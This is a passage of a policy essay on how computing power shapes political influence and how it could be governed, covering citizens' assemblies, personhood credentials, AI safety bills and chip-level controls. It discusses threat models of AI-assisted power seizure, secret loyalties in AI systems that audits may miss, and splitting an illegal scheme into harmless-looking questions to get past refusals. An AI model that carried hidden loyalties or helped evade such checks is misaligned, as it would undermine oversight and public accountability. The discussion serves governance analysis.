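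The philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued in *Equality as a Moral Ideal* (1987) that it matters morally that everyone has enough, not that everyone has the same amount. His argument is persuasive for many political uses of compute. Someone who needs to understand a bill, complain to a regulator or find out which benefits she can claim is no worse off because a company could do the same a million times.

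People might not need much computing power. Suppose a chip can process 1,000 words a second and a legislature produces five million words of bills and amendments a year. The American share of eight minutes would be enough to process about a tenth of those words, and the European share of 12 hours would be enough to process them all more than eight times. People could also share the work, since an analysis useful to one volunteer is useful to the other eleven.

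Harry Brighouse and Adam Swift's *Equality, Priority, and Positional Goods* (2006) discusses goods whose value to a person depends on how much other people have. A university degree, for example, is worth less in the job market when everyone has one. Computing power used for lobbying is partly like this, because lobbyists compete for legislators' limited time. Raising the minimum amount that everyone has therefore helps less than it seems to, and limiting how much the strongest side can use may help the weaker side even if the weaker side gets no more.

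A guaranteed minimum of computing power should probably come first, because people who can't follow a decision can't contest it. This would satisfy someone who thinks citizens need only a real opportunity to take part, but it would fall short of the roughly equal chances to affect policy that Rawls wanted. Republican theorists would add that citizens must have a right to the minimum, since a company or minister who could withdraw it would have power over everyone who relied on it.

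### Countries without compute

Governments without their own AI data centres have no national stock of computing power to share out, and renting a minimum for their citizens would leave them dependent on foreign suppliers. Several countries could instead build a data centre together. Five companies, including Nokia and Telia, are jointly bidding for an AI gigafactory to serve the Nordic and Baltic region (Stan, 2026, *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory*).

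A shared facility's voting rules would determine whether poorer countries had a say. At CERN, the European physics laboratory, richer members pay more, but every member has one vote on the governing council. At the International Monetary Fund, votes depend largely on the size of a country's economy, and the United States has enough to block major decisions alone. A compute facility that used the IMF's rules would reproduce existing inequalities. CERN's rules would treat states equally, but not people. If Iceland and India both belonged, an Icelander's share of a vote would be more than 3,000 times an Indian's.

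Countries that can't pay may get no access. EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026) says the new sites will serve users who live in participating states. Even within the EU, only 18 of the 27 members had signed the agreement to jointly buy computing time when the call opened.

A shared facility would let its members decide who used its machines, but it wouldn't give them a vote on what American or Chinese companies do with theirs. It could still strengthen them in negotiations. A ministry can refuse a cloud company's terms if it can move its benefits system to a shared site, and it needs only enough capacity there for its essential services. But the country that hosts the site could seize it or cut off its power, and the countries that supply the chips could stop selling them. The EU also depends on foreign suppliers, and the Commission signed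 letters of intent with three American companies, AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm, to secure hardware for the gigafactories.

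## Which rules and checks could keep large holders of computing power accountable?

A shared data centre gives citizens and small countries more bargaining power, but it does not weaken the largest holders of computing power. A legislature can go further by reducing how much computing power affects political decisions, so that a million agents bring their sponsor less influence. It can also restrict what the holders do with their machines. Both approaches need an enforcer, and one strong enough to control the largest data centres could itself become a danger.

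### Limits on political spending

Britain caps what parties and campaign groups may spend before an election. The US Supreme Court rejected such caps in *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976) because it treated limits on campaign spending as limits on speech, although it upheld disclosure rules and limits on donations to candidates. A cap on political uses of AI could therefore probably become law in Britain but not in the United States.

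A cap could help the volunteers in the heating example more than a public allowance would. Suppose the sponsor has 1,000 units of compute, the volunteers have one, and a legislature limits each side to using 20. With r at 0.5 in Tullock's formula, the cap raises the volunteers' chance of winning at least one of ten bills from 27% to 87%. A public allowance of ten extra units for each side raised it only to 63%.

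A spending cap would hardly restrict anyone, because running a trained model is cheap. If a persuasive conversation costs two pence in computing time, £1 million pays for 50 million conversations, roughly one for every registered voter in Britain. Training costs far more, but a company that trained its model for ordinary customers could say none of that cost was political. The law would have to cap the number of conversations or messages instead, and the regulator would need usage records from the companies that run the models.

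Enforcement may also come too late. In July 2018, two years after the referendum on leaving the European Union, Britain's Electoral Commission fined Vote Leave, the official Leave campaign, £61,000. Its offences included exceeding its £7 million spending limit by almost £450,000. And election rules don't usually cover lobbying, so the heating bill's sponsor could stay within every campaign limit while its agents lobbied legislators all year.

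Disclosure is easier to defend in an American court. A public register could require anyone who lobbies with AI agents to report who pays for them, which officials they contact and how many messages they send. But disclosure can also come too late. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that a new super PAC favouring data centres had disclosed no donations as of 30 September, although it had just spent $400,000 supporting a candidate in South Carolina. Its donors had presumably paid after that date, so voters saw the campaign before they could learn who funded it.

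The heating bill's sponsor already signs its messages, so a register would not stop it from winning. But the register would let legislators see how many of their briefings came from one source. It would also give researchers a record they now lack, showing how much compute each side used and which side won.

### Proof that someone is one human

A public body that receives 20,000 comments may want to know how many people sent them. *Personhood Credentials* (2024), by Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig, Shrey Jain and colleagues, describes a way to find out without collecting names. An issuer checks that someone is a real person and doesn't already have a credential, then gives them a digital one. Cryptography lets the holder prove to a website that they have a credential without revealing who they are, and stops websites from linking their accounts. A comment portal could accept one submission per credential,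 and a state that allowed AI delegates to vote for citizens could use credentials to limit each citizen to one delegate.

The issuer needs a way to recognise people it has already enrolled. World, a company that Sam Altman co-founded, does this by scanning irises. In March 2024, Spain's data protection authority ordered it to stop, partly because of complaints that it had scanned children. A government could use identity documents instead, but it could also refuse credentials to its opponents. Having several issuers reduces that danger but lets one person collect a credential from each.

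People could also rent out their credentials. If a sponsor paid $5 per credential, 20,000 comments would cost $100,000. That expense would have stopped the student who flooded the Federal Communications Commission with comments, but a large industry could easily afford it. Courts could punish people who rent out credentials, but only if they were caught.

Even when nobody cheats, a credential shows only that a human approved a message. The go-kart supporters in Sydney would all have passed this check, and so would the heating bill's sponsor, because it doesn't present its agents as constituents. Proof of personhood protects petitions, polls and other processes that depend on how many people take part, but it has no effect on debates decided by argument.

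### Choosing people by lot

Organisers of a citizens' assembly choose its members at random, usually adjusting for traits such as age, sex and region. The members hear evidence, discuss it and make recommendations. A well-known recent example is Ireland's assembly of 99 citizens and a chair, which met from 2016 to 2018. It recommended ending a near-total ban on abortion, and 66% of voters agreed in a referendum.

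When a panel is selected at random, no one can win seats on it by sending more messages. In a city with a million adults, each has a one in 10,000 chance of a seat on a panel of 100. A sponsor whose AI agents send ten million messages doesn't change those odds, because the agents aren't in the draw and receiving a thousand letters doesn't make a person more likely to be picked.

It offers much less protection against persuasion, because the sponsor has only 100 people to convince. Suppose 45% of the city supports the heating bill, and a conversation with a chatbot raises support by ten percentage points among those who have one, about half the effect that Velez and colleagues found for an openly persuasive conversation. The sponsor would need 20,000 conversations to reach one adult in fifty, which would raise support across the city by 0.2 points. But 100 conversations would reach the whole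 panel and turn a 45–55 defeat into a 55–45 victory.

Ancient Athens had a similar problem with bribery, and eventually assigned jurors to courts by lot on the morning of the trial. Modern assemblies often last for months, so organisers would have to keep members' names secret, record all contact with lobbyists and give each side equal time to speak. They would still struggle to control what members asked chatbots at home.

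A sponsor can also influence who accepts an invitation. Climate Assembly UK, which met in 2020, sent 30,000 letters. About 1,750 people offered to take part, and the organisers chose 110 of them. If a sponsor's supporters were 20% of those invited, and it persuaded half of them to accept while only 6% of everyone else did, its supporters would make up about 68% of the volunteers.

| | Invited | Accept | Share of those available |
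|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsor's supporters | 6,000 | 3,000 | 68% |
| Everyone else | 24,000 | 1,440 | 32% |

Organisers can correct for this by asking people about their opinions and matching the panel to the public, as Climate Assembly UK did for concern about climate change. But the sponsor's supporters could lie about their views. The organisers also need watching. In 2018, seven members of the Irish assembly had to leave because a recruiter had signed them up through acquaintances instead of at random.

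Some governments would rather let everybody take part online, but then the volume of proposals matters again. On a platform with tens of thousands of users, nobody can read every proposal, so an algorithm chooses which ones each person sees. *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* (Grossi, 2026) compares these algorithms to a parliament's rules of order and notes that there is almost no research on which algorithms the platforms should use. Whoever picks the algorithm therefore has much of the power of a chair who decides who may speak, and participants may not notice how that person uses it.

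Assemblies usually only advise. A sponsor that lost before an assembly could use the same million agents to lobby the legislature, which would make the final decision. A law could require legislators to vote publicly on the assembly's proposals, but they could still reject them.

### Rules about what AI may do

Spending limits and assemblies don't stop someone from using computing power to seize control directly. To prevent this, Davidson and colleagues suggest rules for legitimate uses of AI, covering military systems, hacking, AI research and general strategic advice.

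The rules would require governments to buy military AI from several suppliers and to ensure that no single person directs enough of it to stage a coup. AI systems that do AI research should refuse to build secret loyalties into later systems. Government AI should not serve a political party's interests, and all AI systems should follow the law.

Legislatures and military commanders would have to enforce the division of military AI. The other rules depend mostly on AI companies, which would write them into their models' instructions, train the models to follow them and test whether they do. Each company's executives would then be enforcing the rules, and they are among the people most likely to want an exception. So Davidson and colleagues also want outside auditors to look for secret loyalties, and security measures that even senior executives can't bypass. But an audit may miss a loyalty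 that affects a system's behavior only once it is in use.

Strategic advice is the hardest area to write rules for. An AI system may advise a president on how to win a vote in parliament, but it should not help cancel an election. Many requests fall between these, such as asking how to replace the head of a statistics office or which judges are near retirement. Someone could also split an illegal scheme into dozens of harmless-looking questions and put each to a different copy of the system.

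### Machines that refuse

*Liberty by Design* (Fisher, 2025) points out that an institution run entirely by AI would have no staff to refuse illegal orders or tell the public about them, so the AI systems themselves would have to refuse such orders.

*Law-Following AI* (2025), by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, argues that developers should design AI agents to refuse seriously illegal acts, no matter who orders them. It uses the term "AI henchmen" for agents that are loyal to their masters but indifferent to the law. A government could require law-following agents in its contracts, and courts could settle what the law means.

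Requiring machines to refuse illegal orders works only as long as the law itself limits power. In March 1933 the German parliament passed the Enabling Act, which let Hitler's cabinet make laws without parliament. The police had arrested many Communist deputies or driven them into hiding, and stormtroopers surrounded the building during the vote. If a machine had treated the Act as valid, it would have obeyed almost every order that followed. To reject the Act, it would have had to decide a constitutional question itself, and people might not want a machine to have that power in less obvious cases.

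*Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic's published guidance to its models, says they should refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately, as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. To judge whether a use of power is legitimate, a model should consider whether the process is fair, whether the power remains subject to real checks such as courts and elections, and whether its holder acts openly. The guidance forbids outright helping anyone seize extreme and illegitimate control, and leaves smaller cases to the model's judgement.

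Anthropic enforces this guidance on itself and can rewrite it. The guidance covers the company's general models but not every specialised one. Outsiders can test how a released model responds to requests, but they can't easily check what a more capable model inside the company has learned to do.

The guidance would probably also let a model work for the heating bill's sponsor. The sponsor breaks no law, the legislature can still refuse it, and it signs everything it sends. These questions help people recognise a coup, but don't help them decide how much honest influence is too much.

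### Rival institutions with their own machines

A legislature with AI of its own could monitor a ministry much more closely. Suppose the ministry makes a million decisions a year, and 20 parliamentary staff each read ten a day for 220 days. They would see 4.4% of the decisions, and if five of the million involved an abuse of power, they would have about a 20% chance of finding at least one. AI agents could read all the decisions and pass the unusual ones to staff. Fisher wants legislatures and courts to expand their oversight in this way, with humans still in charge.

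To check a ministry, legislatures and courts would need access to its records, a budget that the executive can't cut and models that the executive doesn't control. A court that rented the same model as the ministry it was judging would probably miss the same errors. Legislatures don't always protect such capacity. In 1995, the US Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment, which advised it on science, to save money.

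Davidson and colleagues recommend sharing the most capable AI systems among several institutions and having governments buy critical ones from independent suppliers. A dispute in early 2026 showed that having several suppliers can also weaken one check, a supplier's refusal to allow certain uses. Anthropic would not let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. After talks failed, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, The Hill reported. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon, which it said contained similar limits.

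Competition among suppliers keeps a government from depending on one company, but it also prevents any single company from stopping the government by refusing to cooperate. Limits on the state are more secure when the law applies them to every supplier. In June, Senator Adam Schiff proposed such a law, the Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act. It would set rules for AI in autonomous weapons and surveillance, according to UPI's *Sen. Schiff introduces bill to restrict Defense Department's use of AI*.

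### Who controls Anthropic?

A company could also build checks into its own structure. Anthropic's October 2026 filing to sell shares to the public described two bodies with power over the company, as Fortune reported in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...* (2026).

The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the company's board. Its trustees may not directly hold company stock, so they don't gain from a rising share price the way most directors do. If the trustees think executives are misusing the company's models, they can elect directors who will replace them. But the trustees have to find out about the misuse first, and a small group inside the company could hide it. The trust's power has no end date, although it can be amended.

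On almost everything else, the seven co-founders have 50.1% of the vote through a single share that their joint company holds, so they can outvote all the other shareholders combined. The founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity, but doing so would not reduce this vote. They lose it only after the joint company has had fewer than three of them in it for 90 days.

The founders can therefore stop investors from forcing the company to put profit first, and the trust can stop the founders from choosing most of the board. Neither arrangement gives a say to the people affected by the company's models. If the trustees and founders agreed to abuse the company's power, only outsiders such as courts and regulators could stop them.

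Even a clear legal power to remove an executive may not work. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. Employee pressure defeated the board in this case, but in other circumstances it might restrain an executive.

Critics still see ordinary self-interest in Anthropic's lobbying, despite the company's unusual structure. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) calls a draft law that the company had been circulating in Congress much weaker than the leading safety bill at the time. He argues that the draft might make it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model.

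### Three bills in Congress

As of early December 2026, Congress had three major proposals for regulating the most capable AI models, none of which had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
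|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Rep. Trahan (Democrat) | Sen. Schiff (Democrat) | Reps. Beyer and Jacobs (Democrats), Rep. Maloy (Republican) |
| Power over models | Government can block dangerous ones but sets no binding safety standards | Developers need approval before release | Developers must meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary can block release |
| Evaluators | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government staff inside the companies |
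| Status | Revised version of a July bill | Introduced on 3 December | Discussion draft |

The original FRONTIER Act had Republican and Democratic sponsors and has been with House committees since 23 July, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It would have overridden some state laws. Hashim, Irwin and Ford's *Policy can still work on short timelines* (2026) reports that Trahan's revised version sets a national minimum instead, and also covers the risk of AI that improves itself. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who co-led the original, has not formally joined the new one.

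The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. Evaluators would test models before a company used them internally and before release. The internal check matters because a group planning to seize power would probably keep its best system to itself. The regulator could limit how fast capabilities grow and require human oversight of AI research. Developers would be liable when their models took unintended actions that harmed third parties. The Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers almost at once, but most other measures would take 18 months to start. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, the sponsors call their plan "a floor – not a ceiling" for state laws.

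California, New York and Illinois already have laws on transparency, safety plans and incident reporting for the most capable AI models, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). In November California also released proposals for emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside AI companies.

All three federal bills depend on evaluators who know what to look for. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) warned in June that a similar federal proposal relied on test methods and certified assessors that did not yet exist and would take years to develop. Independent evaluators may also become dependent on the companies that hire them. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have required Congress's audit office to report on this risk every year, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act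 Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* criticized the same version for giving whistleblowers no way to report violations. This gap is serious because an employee may be the only person outside a secret plan who sees it.

These bills are about dangerous models and were not written to equalise political influence. The July FRONTIER Act required a report within 72 hours if a model deceived its developer or escaped its developer's control. A model that followed its owner's instructions and helped win every vote in a legislature would not have to be reported under either condition. The bills could make a coup harder, but someone worried about the heating bill's sponsor would still need lobbying rules.

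### Europe's threshold

The European Union already regulates AI models by the amount of computation used to train them. Its AI Act presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk (Ansari, 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*). The developer must then assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission can fine companies that don't comply up to 3% of their worldwide turnover, or €15 million if that is more. Britain instead relies on voluntary testing by its AI Security Institute.

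A fixed threshold goes out of date quickly. The computation used to train leading models has doubled about every six months, so raising the threshold tenfold, as some researchers recommend, would offset only about 20 months of growth. Developers also report their own computation figures, and Ansari found no independent technical check on them in the EU, Britain or the United States.

A rule on total computing capacity would come closer to measuring a holder's political influence than a training threshold does. The 2025 persuasion experiments showed that a small model can persuade well with good engineering. A sponsor could run a million copies of such a model without coming near the EU's threshold, which counts only the computing used for training.

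The United States briefly had such a rule. An executive order of October 2023 required companies to report clusters with fast networking that could perform more than 10²⁰ operations per second, about as many as 50,000 H100s. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Ansari thinks the order at least showed that such reporting is practical, although nobody tested whether companies reported accurately.

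### Who would stop the regulator?

A state that could monitor every large data centre and shut down any of them might become the most dangerous holder of computing power. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues, supports regulating compute but warns that badly designed rules could centralise power. This warning is more serious if, as nonplus estimates, most of the risk of extreme power concentration involves a head of government.

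A regulator with the power to shut down a data centre doesn't necessarily have the power to use it, so ordering SpaceX to switch off Colossus 2 wouldn't give the regulator a million AI agents. But the threat of a shutdown can still give it influence. A company that needs approval for every new model has a reason to please whoever grants it, perhaps by making its chatbot more favourable to the president. The MONITOR Act's licences and the SAFE AI Act's embedded evaluators would make it harder for companies to escape control, which would also give a bad government more to threaten them with.

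The government would still have some power if it refused to pass a law. According to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, the Commerce Department used an export law to shut down two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, because of their hacking abilities. A government that wants to stop a model will look for a statute that lets it, and one written for exports may lack suitable safeguards.

*FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, describes safeguards in the July version of the bill. A developer could demand a quick hearing at which the Commerce Secretary would have to justify an order restricting a model on grounds of imminent catastrophe. A federal court could then review the order. Congress would receive every order, and no federal official could use another route to restrict a model on those grounds. Developers who disobeyed would face penalties of up to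 $10 million per violation per day. These rules would reduce the government's discretion more than its strength, which is what republican theorists ask for. They could still fail if judges deferred to any claim about national security, or if an order blocked a model for the last three weeks of an election campaign.

Some proposals would give the state much more power. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, calls for a plan that includes automated, continuous monitoring of AI hardware, according to the text on congress.wiki. The MIRI Technical Governance Team's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* notes approvingly that even nationalisation is among the options. Nationalising the AI industry would give the state the power both to stop the machines and to use them.

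### What the hardware allows

Engineers can't yet build a complete system for controlling compute. Ansari rates 20 ways of monitoring chips, verifying what they do or enforcing limits on them. Cloud companies already record who rents which chips and for how long, and electricity meters can reveal a large data centre. Software can distinguish AI training from other work with 95% accuracy when customers aren't trying to hide what they're doing.

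Even with that accuracy, most alarms would be false if secret training runs are rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 large computing jobs are secret training runs, and the software correctly identifies 95% of each kind of job. It will flag nine or ten of the secret runs and about 50 innocent jobs, so about five in six alarms will be false. Inspectors would have to investigate many companies and universities that had done nothing wrong, and a government could use those inspections to harass its critics.

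Ansari describes a more ambitious proposal that would put the controls inside the chip. Each chip would contain 10,000 tiny security blocks that count down an allowance and stop the chip when the allowance runs out. The blocks would take up less than 1% of an H100. To keep working, the chip would need a new licence signed with a secret digital key, so whoever held the key could shut down every such chip in the world.

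Sastry, Heim and colleagues discuss requiring several parties to agree before certain uses of compute can go ahead. The same idea could apply to the key. Suppose five institutions each held part of it, and any three together could stop a chip. If each had an independent 10% chance of falling under a would-be dictator's control, the chance that at least three did would be about 0.9%. If the president appointed the heads of three of them, those three could fall together, and the chance could be close to 10%, as it would be if one institution held the whole key. Splitting the key would also slow legitimate shutdowns, since three institutions would have to agree in an emergency.

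Nobody has a working prototype of these controls. Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop them, and another four years to spread them widely enough to be useful. By then, more countries may be able to make advanced chips, and those countries could leave the controls out.

### One controller or several powers?

The main alternative to central control is to keep several powerful holders and let them restrain one another. A simple model shows what the choice depends on. Suppose five companies each have a 2% chance over ten years of making a successful attempt to take power. The chance that at least one succeeds is

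1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 9.6%.

A single controller that could prevent all five attempts would be safer only if its own chance of abusing that position were below 9.6%. If the companies watched one another well enough to halve each one's chance, the threshold would fall to 4.9%. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. But in this model, a central controller has to be much more trustworthy when the companies are good at restraining each other.

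Competition also has risks that the model leaves out. Rivals may skip safety tests to get ahead, and the companies could cooperate against the public.

Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, propose a system of checks among four kinds of actor: people, the state, businesses and some advanced AI systems. They treat AI as an actor because of what it does in society, without claiming that it is conscious or a person. Dividing power this way makes sense, but counting the AI separately could help its owner avoid blame. If a company's model manipulates a legislature, courts should still be able to hold the company responsible.

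A divided system seems safer than a single controller, as long as the state keeps a narrow power to stop a company in an emergency. A regulator could inspect large data centres but would have to prove its case in court to close one, and the legislature would have enough computing power to check both. The regulator should not run AI systems for the president or choose the models that courts and legislators use. This arrangement depends on officials obeying courts, so it would offer little protection where they have already stopped.

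Countries would also need a way to check one another, since no court can order both the United States and China to switch off a data centre. Ansari argues that hardware for a treaty would only need to reveal tampering, not prevent it, like the seals that international inspectors put on nuclear equipment. Each country could then keep running its own machines, and the others would find out if it broke the agreement, though they would still have to decide how to respond.
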